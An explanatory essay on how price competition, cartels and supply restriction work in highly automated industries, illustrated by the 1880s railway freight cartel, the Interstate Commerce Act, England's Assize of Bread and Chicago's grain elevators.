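# Automated production: price competition, cartels and supply restriction

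## How competition, collusion and supply restriction work

Automated production is production in which machines and software do nearly all the work, so most of the cost is plant and little is labour. Power stations and chip factories already come close to it. Optimists expect that if much more of the economy worked this way, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the machines, until people needed little money to live well. Pessimists expect that a few owners would instead restrict output, keep prices high and take the savings as profit.

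Continuations' *Modeling The AGI Economy*, a blog post about an economy in which AI can do most human work, sets out both views and says that competition and redistribution of income determine which one holds. It supports this with a simulation in which two firms keep prices high and thirty bring them down. But the post sets the number of firms by hand, when it is uncertain how many sellers would survive and whether they would compete. It also warns that the code may contain bugs. The legal scholar Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, takes the darker view. He expects AI and robotics, which firms can scale up almost without limit, to produce a few "megafirms" that antitrust law cannot restrain, and some form of regulation to replace antitrust law. The traditional model is utility-style regulation, which limits the prices of a private seller of a necessity and usually obliges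 it to serve everyone on equal terms. Crane thinks price limits based on a firm's costs and revenues would be a poor fit for the megafirms, and expects the law instead to dictate the goals that their AI systems are programmed to pursue. He admits that all this is speculative.

### Competing on price and competing on quantity

In a simple example, buyers will pay a price of P = 100 − Q per unit when sellers offer Q units in total. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each cut of 1 in the price sells one more unit. Every producer has a marginal cost of 10, meaning each additional unit costs 10 to make, and for now there are no other costs.

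In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described sellers who compete by setting prices. Suppose that two sellers offer identical goods and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. If the first asks 55, the second can take the whole market by asking 54, and the first then does better at 53. Undercutting is profitable at any price above 10, the cost of making a unit. So the price falls to 10, buyers take 90 units, and neither seller earns anything beyond its costs. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers seem too few to eliminate profit. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give three standard cases in which the price can stay above cost: the goods differ, the plants are too small to serve everybody, or the sellers compete repeatedly.

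In Antoine Cournot's 1838 model, each seller decides how much to make, and the price settles at the level where everything sells. A seller whose rival makes q units earns the most by making (90 − q)/2. When both follow that rule, each makes 30, the total is 60, the price is 40 and each earns 900. With n sellers, the price is 10 + 90/(n + 1), which is 32.5 for three sellers and 19 for nine. It approaches 10 as the number of sellers grows.

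Whether Bertrand's or Cournot's model fits better depends on how quickly sellers can expand. A software company that could serve twice as many customers tomorrow is close to Bertrand's case, while a paper mill, which takes longer to expand, is closer to Cournot's, even though paper mills quote prices. If two sellers have each built plant for 30 units, neither gains by cutting its price below 40, because neither has anything more to sell. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, therefore treats competition in capacity as closely related to quantity competition.

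Both 10 and 40 are competitive benchmarks, the prices sellers would set if they competed only once and each maximised its own profit. A price four times marginal cost can therefore arise without collusion.

### What fixed costs do

If each seller also has a fixed cost of 500 a round, which it must pay however much it makes, price competition still drives the price down to 10. That price covers only the cost of running the plant, so each seller loses the full 500. A seller that charged more would lose all its customers, and shutting down would not recover the 500 if it has already been spent on buildings and machines. Sellers in that position keep producing at any price above 10, so prices too low to cover fixed costs can last as long as the plant does. Because the loss always equals the fixed cost, a seller stands to lose a larger share of its spending as automation shifts that spending from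 wages to machines.

Quantity competition is less intense. Two sellers each make a profit of 400 after paying for their plants, and three make about 6 each. With four, each would lose 176, so the market supports three sellers. Under price competition it supports only one, because a potential second seller can foresee that the price would fall to 10 and stays out, which leaves the first free to set its price. Intense rivalry after entry can therefore produce a monopoly. The optimists' forecast also cannot hold in its purest form, because the price has to cover the cost of a plant. The lowest price that does so in this market is about 16, or about 23 if two sellers share the market and both plants must be covered.

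### Cartels and the temptation to cheat

A single owner of all the plants would take into account that each extra unit lowers the price of every other. Joint profit before fixed costs, (P − 10) × Q, peaks at 2,025, with 45 units sold at a price of 55. Output is half the competitive level. Buyers lose about 3,040, of which the sellers gain 2,025. The remaining 1,010 or so is lost because units that buyers valued at more than their production cost are no longer made.

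Separate sellers can reach the same outcome through an explicit cartel, in which they communicate and agree on prices, output or market shares. They may also reach it, or come close, through tacit collusion, in which they watch and react to one another and keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economists call this "collusion" only because the outcome resembles a cartel's.

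Both routes require supply restriction, which means making or selling less than would maximize a seller's own profit, in order to raise the price. In a cartel of two, each member makes 22.5 units and earns 1,012.5. If one member maximized only its own profit for that round while the other kept making 22.5, it would make 33.75 units. The price would drop to 43.75, its profit would rise to 1,139 and the other's would fall to 759. Each member of the cartel is therefore restricting its supply by 11.25 units. A seller that cuts output because the price has fallen below its running cost is not restricting supply in this sense.

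Supply restriction is hard to prove because outsiders rarely know how much a seller would otherwise have produced, especially in a growing market. This difficulty decided part of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a maker of cheap generic cigarettes, accused a larger rival of selling below cost to force generic prices up and slow the growth of generics. In the five years after the alleged scheme began, generics grew from 4% of the American cigarette market to more than 15%. Any restriction could therefore only have made generics grow more slowly than they otherwise would have, and the Court found no evidence that this had happened.

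When sellers compete on price, cheating is far more tempting. A cartel member that charges 54 while the other keeps to the agreed 55 sells 46 units and earns 2,024, about double its share of the cartel's profit.

### The condition for a stable cartel

The prospect of retaliation in later rounds can deter sellers from cheating on collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues write that retaliation must cost the cheat more than it gained, and that the other sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. In the simplest version, all sellers return permanently to the competitive price. Real sellers have used other methods. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to run head to head against a single competitor's ships.

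The simple version yields an exact condition. Let n equal sellers share a cartel profit of π per round, and let δ be the discount factor, the present value of one unit of profit earned in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and patient sellers have a high one. A seller who keeps to the cartel price earns π/n in every round, which is worth

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller who undercuts by a hair takes the whole of π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is at least as good if π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

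δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9. The profit π cancels out of the condition, so the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the market. Fixed costs that sellers must pay in any event also cancel out, so expensive plant increases the losses from a price war without changing the threshold.

If sellers discount only at the interest rate r per round, δ = 1/(1 + r), and the condition becomes n ≤ 1 + 1/r. At 5% a year, up to 21 firms could sustain the cartel price if they can react to one another once a year. If they can react daily, the interest rate per round falls to about 0.013% and the limit rises to about 7,500 firms.

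It is unlikely that 7,500 firms would hold a price together. The calculation shows that no seller would gain by cutting its price if every seller expected all the others to keep to 55 and to punish any cut, but not how thousands of firms would come to share that expectation. By the same reasoning, patient sellers can sustain any price between 10 and 55, and a price of 10 in every round is always an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory does not predict which of these prices an industry will settle on.

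Collusion without communication seems to occur mostly in very small groups. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, reviewed the European Commission's merger cases and found that the Commission rarely saw a danger of tacit collusion, and then mostly in markets with two sellers of similar size. Laboratory results are consistent with this. Davies and Olczak note that prosecuted cartels are larger, averaging six members, often of very unequal size. The merger and cartel evidence is indirect, because merger decisions record what officials believed and prosecutions cover only the cartels that were caught. Still, the contrast fits the idea that explicit communication helps firms collude where patience alone would not be enough.

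Sellers who compete on quantity face a similar threshold, a discount factor of 0.53 when there are two of them. In the example, a seller gains only about 127 by cheating, but the punishment is also mild because each still earns 900 once ordinary competition resumes.

### What helps collusion, and what automation changes

Ivaldi and colleagues alter one feature of the two-seller market at a time and recompute the threshold. A higher threshold means that collusion is harder. Round numbers put into their formulas give these values:

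| Market | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers, visible prices, steady demand | 0.50 |
| Three equal sellers | 0.67 |
| Two sellers who can change prices only every twelfth round | 0.94 |
| 20% chance each round that an outsider enters and sells at cost | 0.56 |
| 20% chance each round that demand vanishes, which sellers cannot tell from cheating | 0.63 |
| Demand 20% above or below average, at random | 0.55 |
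| Demand growing by 20% a round | 0.42 |
| Demand shrinking by 20% a round | 0.63 |
| 20% chance each round of an invention that drives out an incumbent | 0.63 |
| One seller with half the other's capacity | 0.67 |

Automation most clearly affects reaction speed and the visibility of prices, and both effects favour collusion. Software can read a competitor's price and respond within seconds. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces this research back to 1999 work on electronic commerce conducted by software agents, where automated repricing links monitoring and retaliation in a loop. The theory paper *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) adds that public data on prices and quantities reduce the computation a firm needs to detect cheating, so rules meant to make markets transparent could help sellers collude. This argument applies only where buyers pay the published price. In the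 cigarette market of the 1980s, for example, list prices rose steadily while coupons and rebates cut what smokers paid.

Large buyers can also defend themselves against collusion by buying in bulk, as the American government has done with vaccines. Larger orders are more worth winning, and they delay the point at which rivals can retaliate against a firm that undercuts them.

Faster repricing does not make plants quicker to build. Capacity comes in large units that last for decades, and once a rival has built a plant, the others cannot undo it. Ivaldi and colleagues describe work by the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn, which found that sellers cannot collude on capacity when demand is constant and plants never wear out. Collusion becomes possible when demand grows, because sellers then build often enough to punish one another. Automation could therefore make it easier to collude on current prices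 while leaving collusion on investment about as hard as before.

Automation's effect on entry and the number of sellers is harder to predict and probably differs by industry. Collusion cannot last where newcomers can enter freely, and expensive plant keeps them out. In the worked example, raising the fixed cost from 500 to 1,000 reduces the number of sellers the market can support under quantity competition from three to one. But *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, notes that automated pricing can lower businesses' costs and barriers to entry. If general-purpose robots that can switch between products arrive, they would lower both much further.

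Sellers with similar products and costs can more easily settle on a common price and notice when one of them cuts it. A seller with a clear lead in cost or quality has more to gain from undercutting and less to fear from retaliation. Brand loyalty has an ambiguous effect because it reduces both the gain from undercutting and the harm from retaliation. Rivals who buy the same machines and license the same software will tend to have similar costs, which favours collusion, though periods of rapid technical change make it harder. Sellers' software can still differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that collusion between AI agents becomes harder when one is less patient or has poorer market data. A threat to punish price cuts is less credible from an agent that cannot reliably detect them.

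Spare capacity can both undermine and support collusion, because a seller needs it to cheat and its rivals need it to retaliate. Once the smaller sellers could together supply the whole market, any further capacity only increases the temptation to cheat. An automated plant costs nearly as much idle as running, so its owner keeps almost the full price of every extra unit sold. In the simple model this does not make cheating more tempting, because the profits from continued collusion rise in proportion. It may well do so for a firm deep in debt, which might not survive to collect those later profits.

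Unstable demand makes collusion harder. Booms raise the reward for cheating by undercutting the agreed price, and in a slump sellers may mistake falling sales for cheating and start a price war, as happened among American railways in the 1880s. Automation has no obvious effect on demand itself, but better forecasting should help sellers tell a slump from cheating.

Legal penalties make a cartel less valuable to its members. Suppose two members each earn 1,012.5 a round and expect to pay an average of 200 of it in fines, while a member who undercuts the cartel avoids the fines. The threshold then rises from 0.50 to 0.60. This assumption is realistic in Britain, where the CMA offers leniency to firms that confess and up to £250,000 to informants, while convicted firms face fines of up to 10% of turnover. Automation weakens this deterrent to the extent that sellers who share software no longer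 need to keep talking to each other. However, the authorities now use AI to screen markets for cartels.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

Cartel penalties apply to agreements between firms, and a high price alone does not prove an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In *Brooke Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". It also thought tacit collusion was difficult to achieve, because firms that cannot talk to each other must rely on ambiguous signals that others may misread. That judgement was about human managers, and it would be weaker if firms' signals were faster and clearer.

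The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) shows why the distinction matters. Telephone subscribers complained that four regional companies, which together provided at least 90% of local service, had stayed out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said that competing there could bring in quick money but would still not be right. The Court dismissed the complaint because it contained no facts suggesting that the companies had agreed beforehand, rather than each separately deciding not to compete. The Court accepted that an agreement may be "tacit or express", but a tacit agreement in law still requires a meeting of minds, which a court infers from circumstances. What economists call tacit collusion may involve none.

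American courts look for a "plus factor", evidence beyond parallel prices that points to conspiracy. Cigarette wholesalers alleged overcharges of nearly $12 billion in a case that went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The trial judge had ruled for the manufacturers, finding no plus factor and only "conscious parallelism".

European law similarly lets firms adapt intelligently to what their competitors do but forbids them to coordinate through direct or indirect contact, according to Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange*.

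Coordination through pricing software can be legal, illegal or hard to classify. Two online poster sellers plainly broke British law when they agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA found against them in 2016. Rivals who pass confidential data through a shared software supplier may also break the law, even if they never speak to each other. The law is harder to apply when each firm independently installs a program that follows price rises and punishes cuts, or one that learns to do so, as some algorithms have in simulations. If nobody has agreed to anything, American law offers little basis for action. In Britain, the CMA can also use a market investigation to remedy the effects of coordination without first establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding.

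## Railway freight in the 1880s: a cartel with recurring price wars

American railways in the 1880s employed many people, but they had high fixed costs and low costs for each extra load, as automated production would. A company had to buy land from New York to Chicago, clear it and lay steel rails before it could carry its first ton, but each additional carload then cost little. In a lecture at MIT, the economist Ellison (2022) said railways made up roughly half the value of the American stock market in those years. Many still went bankrupt because competition left them too little revenue to pay for the track.

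The companies responded with pools, which were agreements to divide traffic or revenue and keep rates up. But members soon undercut the agreed rate.

In 1880 a shipper could send freight from Chicago to the East Coast on three railways: the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. Grain was by far their most important cargo. Much of it went on to Europe, which kept grain prices in New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore roughly equal, so shippers chose between the railways mainly by rate. The railways also competed with ships. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) gives the journey to New York as about three weeks by lake and canal, ten days by lake and rail, and three days by rail alone, with the slowest route the cheapest. The water routes froze from about November to late April.

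### The Joint Executive Committee

After earlier pools had failed, the railways formed the Joint Executive Committee to govern eastbound freight from Chicago, and hired Albert Fink, the leading cartel organiser, to run it. Cartels were still legal, so they could do this openly. Fink announced an official rate, which averaged about 25 cents per hundred pounds of grain between 1880 and 1886 and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. The committee also allotted each railway a share of the traffic. To check the shares, Fink paid people to count the cars leaving the Chicago rail yards, which was easy because each car carried its owner's name. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* printed the committee's figures every week.

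Fink therefore knew how much each railway carried but not what it charged. A railway could quote the official rate and quietly give a large shipper a discount. If the Pennsylvania's share jumped one week, the railway might have secretly cut its price, or more shippers than usual might have wanted their grain sent to Philadelphia.

Fink treated his method for dealing with suspected cheats as a trade secret and never published it, but its results are visible in the official rate. The rate was 35 cents just before the first price war in the records, then dropped to 16, stayed low for a long time and jumped back. Lower costs cannot explain the drop, because the cost of hauling grain cannot have halved in a week. Ellison thinks the railways lost money when the rate fell as low as 12 cents.

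### The Green–Porter model

Economists had usually seen such price wars as breakdowns of the cartel, which its members later repaired. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars could instead be part of how a working cartel holds together.

The two sellers in the previous section's worked example each hold output to 22.5 units so that the price is 55. Suppose demand now varies at random, and each seller knows its own output and the market price but not the other's output. If the price falls to 44, the other seller may have overproduced, or buyers may have wanted less that round.

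In the model, the sellers agree in advance on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each restricts its output to 22.5 units. When the price falls below it, for whatever reason, both make the ordinary competitive quantity of 30 units for a fixed number of rounds, then return to 22.5.

A price war must last long enough to deter cheating. Each seller earns an average of 1,012.5 a round by cooperating and 900 under ordinary competition, so a war costs each of them 112.5 a round. A seller who cheats by making 33.75 units gains about 127 once. Suppose the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of rounds when both sellers are honest and in 30% when one cheats. Cheating then raises the chance of a war by 27.5 percentage points, and patient sellers will refrain only if a war lasts at least five rounds. Even if neither seller ever cheats, a five-round war will follow about every forty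 rounds of cooperation, so they will spend about a ninth of their time in wars.

The full condition must also rule out small amounts of cheating. The profit from making one more unit must equal the added risk of a war multiplied by what the war would cost. If the sellers cannot meet that condition at the monopoly output, they must restrict output less. Even if they can, a price somewhat below the monopoly level is more profitable, because it makes cheating less tempting and so allows fewer or shorter wars.

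In this equilibrium no seller ever cheats. When the price drops, every seller is sure that weak demand was the cause, but they still start a price war. If they did not respond to the low price, each would expect the others not to respond to the next one either, and overproducing would become profitable.

Green and Porter listed four conditions for the model to apply. The industry must be stable over time. Sellers must offer the same product and have no way to punish a single seller. They must know one another's costs and see the same market information. That information must be an imperfect guide to what each seller has done. They thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted these conditions well. The last condition is doubtful, because they also wrote that accurate and current market-share figures would rule the model out, and Fink had people counting cars. The model therefore fits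 only if market shares were a poor guide to secret discounts.

They also argued that if price wars hold a cartel together, recurring wars are no reason for governments to leave it alone. Some economists had thought they were, because they took the wars as a sign that competition was already winning.

### What the committee's records show

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the idea on 328 weeks of the committee's data, from January 1880 to April 1886. He had the tonnage of grain, the official rate, whether the Great Lakes were open to ships, and whether newspapers had reported a price war. He estimated two equations together, one for how much grain shippers sent at a given rate and one for the rate the railways charged at a given volume. He could separate the two because the opening of the lakes took traffic from the railways without, he assumed, changing how they set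 prices. Similarly, a switch between cooperation and price war changed the rate but not how much grain shippers wanted to send at any given rate.

When Porter used newspaper reports to date the price wars, he found that the rate for a given volume was about 46% higher in cooperative weeks. He distrusted those reports, so he also estimated the model without them, classing each week as cooperative or a price war according to which pattern of pricing fitted it better. The gap grew to about 72%, and the share of the variation in rates that the model explained rose from 32% to 86%. By this estimate, the railways were in a price war in about 28% of weeks. The average rate was about 28 cents in cooperative weeks and 16 or 17 cents in price wars. Porter estimated that a 1% rise in the rate reduced the railways' freight by 0.8%, which implies that they carried about a third less grain when they cooperated.

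An independent record supports Porter's dating of the cooperative weeks. Mariuzzo and Walsh used an 1893 Senate report to work out when the committee's rate matched the one recommended to all railways. The two rates matched in 251 of the 328 weeks, close to the 246 that Porter classed as cooperative and well above the 203 in the newspaper series.

Finding two kinds of pricing does not explain why the railways switched between them. A cartel that simply fell apart from time to time would produce much the same pattern. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore asked whether the wars were continuous episodes and whether they followed evidence that would have made the railways suspicious.

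Ellison first changed Porter's model of demand to allow for the tendency of strong weeks to follow strong weeks. With this change, the estimated loss of freight when the rate rose by 1% went from 0.8% to 1.8%. The lower estimate was puzzling because it implied that a higher rate would bring in more revenue with less freight to carry, so a profit-maximising cartel should have raised its rate further. The change also raised the estimate of how well the cartel worked. On a scale from 0 (pricing at cost) to 1 (the full monopoly price), the cooperative weeks scored about 0.34 on Porter's figures and 0.85 on Ellison's. Three railways would reach roughly 0.34 under Cournot competition with no collusion. Both calculations assume that the railways priced at cost during the wars.

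The wars turned out to be continuous. In Ellison's estimates, a cooperating cartel had about a 97% chance of still cooperating a week later, and a cartel at war had about a 7% chance of returning to cooperation within a week. Those odds imply, on average, about 38 weeks of cooperation followed by 14 or 15 weeks of war.

Ellison was less successful in finding what set off the wars. A war was somewhat more likely after one railway had taken an unusually large share of the traffic. An unexpected change in total demand also raised the odds, but Ellison's accounts differ on the direction. In his slides, *Dynamic Competition* (2022), he names unexpectedly low demand, as in the model, but in the lecture itself he names unexpectedly high demand. Either way, the effects were barely significant and far too weak to make cheating unprofitable. A railway that took an extra 10% of the market by cheating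 would have raised the chance of a war by only a few percentage points.

Ellison offers two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to punish, or he may have reacted to something that these variables capture badly. With only eight to eleven wars in the data, it is hard to tell which. There is some evidence for the first. Ellison found signs of periods in which the railways carried suspiciously large amounts of grain given the official rate, as they would have if they were giving secret discounts. This contradicts the strict Green–Porter model, in which nobody cheats, but it is compatible with a looser version in which the threat of war limited cheating. Ulen (1979), in *A Critique of Cartel Theory*, quotes John Murray Forbes, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, as saying, "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition."

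Mariuzzo and Walsh later found a stronger trigger outside the railways' own figures. Price wars tended to follow weeks in which grain sold for more in New York than traders had expected. They suggest that each railway saw a boom from which it had not profited and could not tell whether the others had. This fits the theory's requirement of a surprise in demand, although the textbook version has a slump rather than a boom. Unusual market shares had no clear effect in Mariuzzo and Walsh's test.

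The railways' debts may also have made their cartel fragile. *The JEC Revisited* compares the committee with a cartel of express companies in the same years, which were all creditors. It reports no breakdowns in the express cartel and gives a theoretical reason why heavily indebted firms should be less able to keep to an agreement. One pair of cartels is weak evidence, but the point matters for any industry that borrows to build its plant.

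### If Fink had seen every price

If Fink had known every rate as soon as a railway charged it, a price war in the worked example would start whenever a seller cheated and never otherwise. The threat of two rounds of war, instead of five, would be enough to deter cheating, so the sellers would never have to fight. They could also charge the full monopoly price instead of a lower one that made cheating less tempting.

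The committee's rate was 28 cents for 72% of the time and about 16 cents for the rest, an average of a little under 25 cents. Without the price wars it would have been 28 cents throughout, about 14% more, and the cooperative rate might itself have gone up. Collusion would also have been harder to detect, since Porter could detect it only because the rate kept breaking down and recovering. Green and Porter point out that if a threat works so well that nobody ever has to carry it out, it may be impossible to tell from price data whether an industry is colluding or competing.

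Sellers without perfect information can still avoid some price wars. In later theory summarised by MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), a cartel can punish suspected cheats by shifting market share from them to the other members. The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s did this by making companies that sold more than their quota buy from members that had sold less, and Swiss auditors checked the sales figures. American sugar refiners instead tried to make cheating easier to detect. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses notes of the refiners' weekly meetings to show how they standardised their business practices so that price cuts would be easier to spot. Some refiners still cheated, and the others retaliated only mildly.

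### New lines

New railways entered the market, and better information would not have prevented this. The Grand Trunk opened a new line in the summer of 1880, the New York Central added one in March 1883, and the Chicago and Atlantic entered in June 1883 and left in March 1886. The number of railways in the cartel varied between three and five, and the committee set rates throughout.

In Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication of Porter's estimates, rates for a given volume were about 18% lower after the Grand Trunk's line opened and about 31% lower once the Chicago and Atlantic had arrived, whether or not there was a price war. These figures compare successive periods, so they also reflect anything else that changed over those years. When Mariuzzo and Walsh let demand differ from year to year, the declines largely disappeared in the version of the model that estimates which weeks were price wars,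 but remained in the version that uses recorded wars. The working paper *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* also links cuts in the official rate to entry and to the approach of spring, when the lakes would reopen to shipping.

It is less clear whether entry made price wars more frequent, and Mariuzzo and Walsh found that the number of railways had no effect on the cartel's stability. In the simple condition for a stable cartel, going from three sellers to five raises the required discount factor from 0.67 to 0.8, a small difference for companies that could respond to each other every week. The members' larger problem was that high rates financed new track, which then remained in place.

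### The Interstate Commerce Act

Public anger at the pools helped to produce the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the Sherman Act of 1890. According to Glock's *Productive Railroad Cooperation*, the two acts together effectively banned pools. The 1887 Act required rates to be reasonable and free of discrimination, made railways publish their rates and keep to them, and in section 5 prohibited the pooling of traffic or revenue (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast 1987, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*). It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory agency. The Supreme Court had already let a state cap the charges of private grain warehouses, in *Munn v. Illinois*, but the Commission at first had little power over the level of rates. Congress gave it authority to set maximum rates in the Hepburn Act of 1906.

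Historians have long disagreed about whom the Act served. In the traditional account, it protected shippers from monopoly. Revisionists argue that it helped the railways keep rates up, which their pools could not do. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a history hostile to regulation, reports that by 1879 pool managers, Fink among them, agreed that their pools needed federal enforcement. Congress instead banned pools, but it also placed a legal duty on every railway to publish its true rate. Fink had lacked such a rule, which made secret discounts harder to give.

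The record of rates supports neither side. After 1887, rates fell on short hauls, where a town often had only one railway, and rose on long hauls such as Chicago to the coast, where several competed. Gilligan and colleagues trace both changes to section 4, which barred a railway from charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. A railway might, for example, charge 30 cents from a small town on its line and 20 cents from Chicago, further away. Section 4 makes it bring the two rates together, and any later discount in Chicago must go to the small town too. Price cuts on the competitive route then lose more revenue, so each railway chooses to carry less there, and the rate moves towards the cartel's level without a cartel. This does not happen where railways compete as fiercely as Bertrand's sellers.

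They tested this by looking at how investors reacted to the Act. Share prices responded favourably both for railways and for companies that shipped over short distances, most of all for railways with many short-haul customers and little exposure to state regulation. They found no sign that the Act had helped railways cooperate on competitive routes. Share prices reflect what investors expected in 1887, and other scholars attribute the rise in long-haul rates to general business conditions. The revisionist case is easier to make for later years. In 1920 Congress gave the Commission power to set minimum rates as well, and allowed pools that the Commission approved. American railways went on setting some rates collectively until 2008, as *The Market That Antitrust Forgot* recounts.

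## Grain storage, bread and milk: price limits on private sellers of necessities

Governments limited what private sellers could charge for necessities long before Congress took up railway rates. The effect of such a limit depends on whether the sellers are holding back output. In the first section's worked example, a single owner of all the plants sells 45 units at a price of 55. If the law caps the price at 30, holding back output no longer raises the price, so the owner does best by selling 70 units, enough to serve everyone who will pay 30. Buyers get more goods for less money, and the owner still earns 900 a round after its fixed cost of 500. A cap below about 16 would do harm, because the owner could not recover the cost of the plant and would not replace it. Where competition already keeps the price down to sellers' costs, a cap either changes nothing or drives some sellers out.

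### The Assize of Bread

Bread was the main food of medieval England, and English kings began to regulate it in the twelfth century. By the thirteenth, their rules had become the Assize of Bread, which lasted about 600 years. According to commentary published by Fordham University, the Assize and two companion texts, one on beer and one on the baker's profit, appear in over half of all statute books of the period.

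The price of a loaf stayed the same while its legal weight changed with the market price of wheat. A small loaf cost a farthing, a quarter of a penny, and officials looked up its required weight in a table. A blog post by jefftk, *English Bread Regulations*, compares the surviving versions of the table. When a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) cost six shillings, most of them required a farthing loaf to weigh as much as 272 silver pennies, or about 400 grams. When wheat cost one shilling, the loaf had to weigh six times as much. Charleston County Public Library's *Charleston's Daily Bread*, a history of the assize that the South Carolina city ran from 1750 to 1858, explains that coins were too inflexible to follow every change in the cost of grain. A baker could not raise the price by a tenth of a farthing but could make the loaf an ounce lighter.

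The table also determined what the baker kept. When wheat was six shillings a quarter, a baker had to sell 288 farthing loaves to recover its cost. At one shilling, 48 farthing loaves were enough, but each was larger, so the total weight was about 114 kilograms at either price. Any remaining bread from the quarter had to cover fuel, wages and the baker's living. This allowance was therefore a fixed amount of bread, worth six times as much at the higher wheat price, although the baker's other costs did not necessarily change with the price of wheat.

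Historians long thought that the lawmakers had miscalculated and failed to give bakers the intended stable allowance. Davis (2004), in *Baking for the common good*, disputes this and argues that the scheme makes more sense in light of the economic and moral ideas behind it. Later versions made the allowance explicit. An Oxford notice from around 1800 started from wheat at 12s 6d a bushel, added "a due allowance" for the baker, and arrived at a penny loaf of just under five ounces.

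Enforcement was local and fairly simple, because anyone with a pair of scales could check a loaf. Courts fined bakers who sold short weight and could send the worst offenders to the pillory. In July 1795 the Vice-Chancellor of Oxford University, who supervised the city's bread, fined a baker £5 for bread 20 ounces short. Quality was harder to police, and a seller who cannot raise the price can still lower the quality. The Federation of Bakers' *History of bread* records a 1757 report that accused bakers of whitening bread with alum, lime, chalk and powdered bones. Parliament banned the additives, but some bakers kept using them.

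The Assize probably lasted so long because it did not limit the price of grain. After a bad harvest, a fixed price for a loaf of fixed weight would have ruined bakers or emptied their shops. Under the Assize, the loaf shrank instead, so bakers stayed in business. Officials needed to know only the price of wheat, which was public, and never had to examine a baker's accounts. But the Assize could not make bread cheap in a famine, because it limited the baker's share of the price but not the farmer's or the grain merchant's.

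By the early nineteenth century, the case for limiting that share had weakened. London had many bakers, and a parliamentary committee concluded in 1815 that competition among them would serve buyers better than magistrates could. Parliament ended the Assize in London that year and in the rest of the country in 1836. The Assize may even have weakened competition by giving every baker in a town a common price, which sellers who collude tacitly must otherwise find for themselves. Bakers in some places without an assize voluntarily agreed to follow its method.

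Evidence on prices after the controls ended is thin. The Federation of Bakers says that bread prices rose sharply. But in 1815 Parliament also passed the Corn Laws, which raised the duty on imported wheat, and the harvest of 1816 was disastrous, so the rise is weak evidence of the Assize's effect. In *The End of the Assize*, an outline of a doctoral project, Walton proposes to separate these effects with data from 1800 to 1870. The Federation's history of the trade does not show whether bakers supplied more bread or less.

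### Chicago's grain elevators

Chicago's nineteenth-century grain warehouses were closer to automated production than any bakery of the time. *Chicago's Other Skyscrapers* (Leslie, 2020) describes how a dozen labourers in the 1840s took a full day to load 40,000 bushels of grain onto a lake boat. In the steam-powered warehouses that Joseph Moulton built from 1855, one worker could unload that much from railway cars in an hour. Belts with metal scoops lifted the grain to the top, where a hopper weighed it and an inspector graded it. A rotating chute then dropped it into a bin with other grain of the same grade, and it later flowed down by gravity into a ship. The machinery gave the buildings their name, grain elevators. Moulton's first one held 800,000 bushels and nearly doubled the city's storage capacity.

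Each elevator needed land between the river and railway tracks, and a railway to supply it with grain. Cronon (1991), in *Nature's Metropolis*, counts seventeen elevators in 1870, each with a contract for all the grain that one railway delivered. In return, the railway took a percentage of the elevator's profits. Five partnerships ran all the large elevators, and the ten to fifteen men behind them had such close financial ties that they acted as a single bloc. American Heritage (1964), a history magazine, traces their pool to an 1866 agreement and reports that each firm owned a share in each of the others.

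This cartel was better protected against cheating than the railways' Joint Executive Committee. An elevator that cut its rate would have gained little grain, because the railway decided where the grain went, and some of that grain would have come from firms it partly owned. The owners agreed their rates every year and printed them in the newspapers each January. There are no reports of price wars like the railways' repeated ones.

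The usual charge in the 1860s was two cents a bushel, which covered receiving the grain, twenty days' storage and loading. Cronon puts this at about 5% of the cost of moving grain from the farm to New York. A farm newspaper estimated in 1864 that the elevators together took in about $1 million a year, and their operators declared personal incomes of $30,000 to $100,000. These were large sums for the time, but the profit rate can't be calculated because the elevators' costs are missing from the record.

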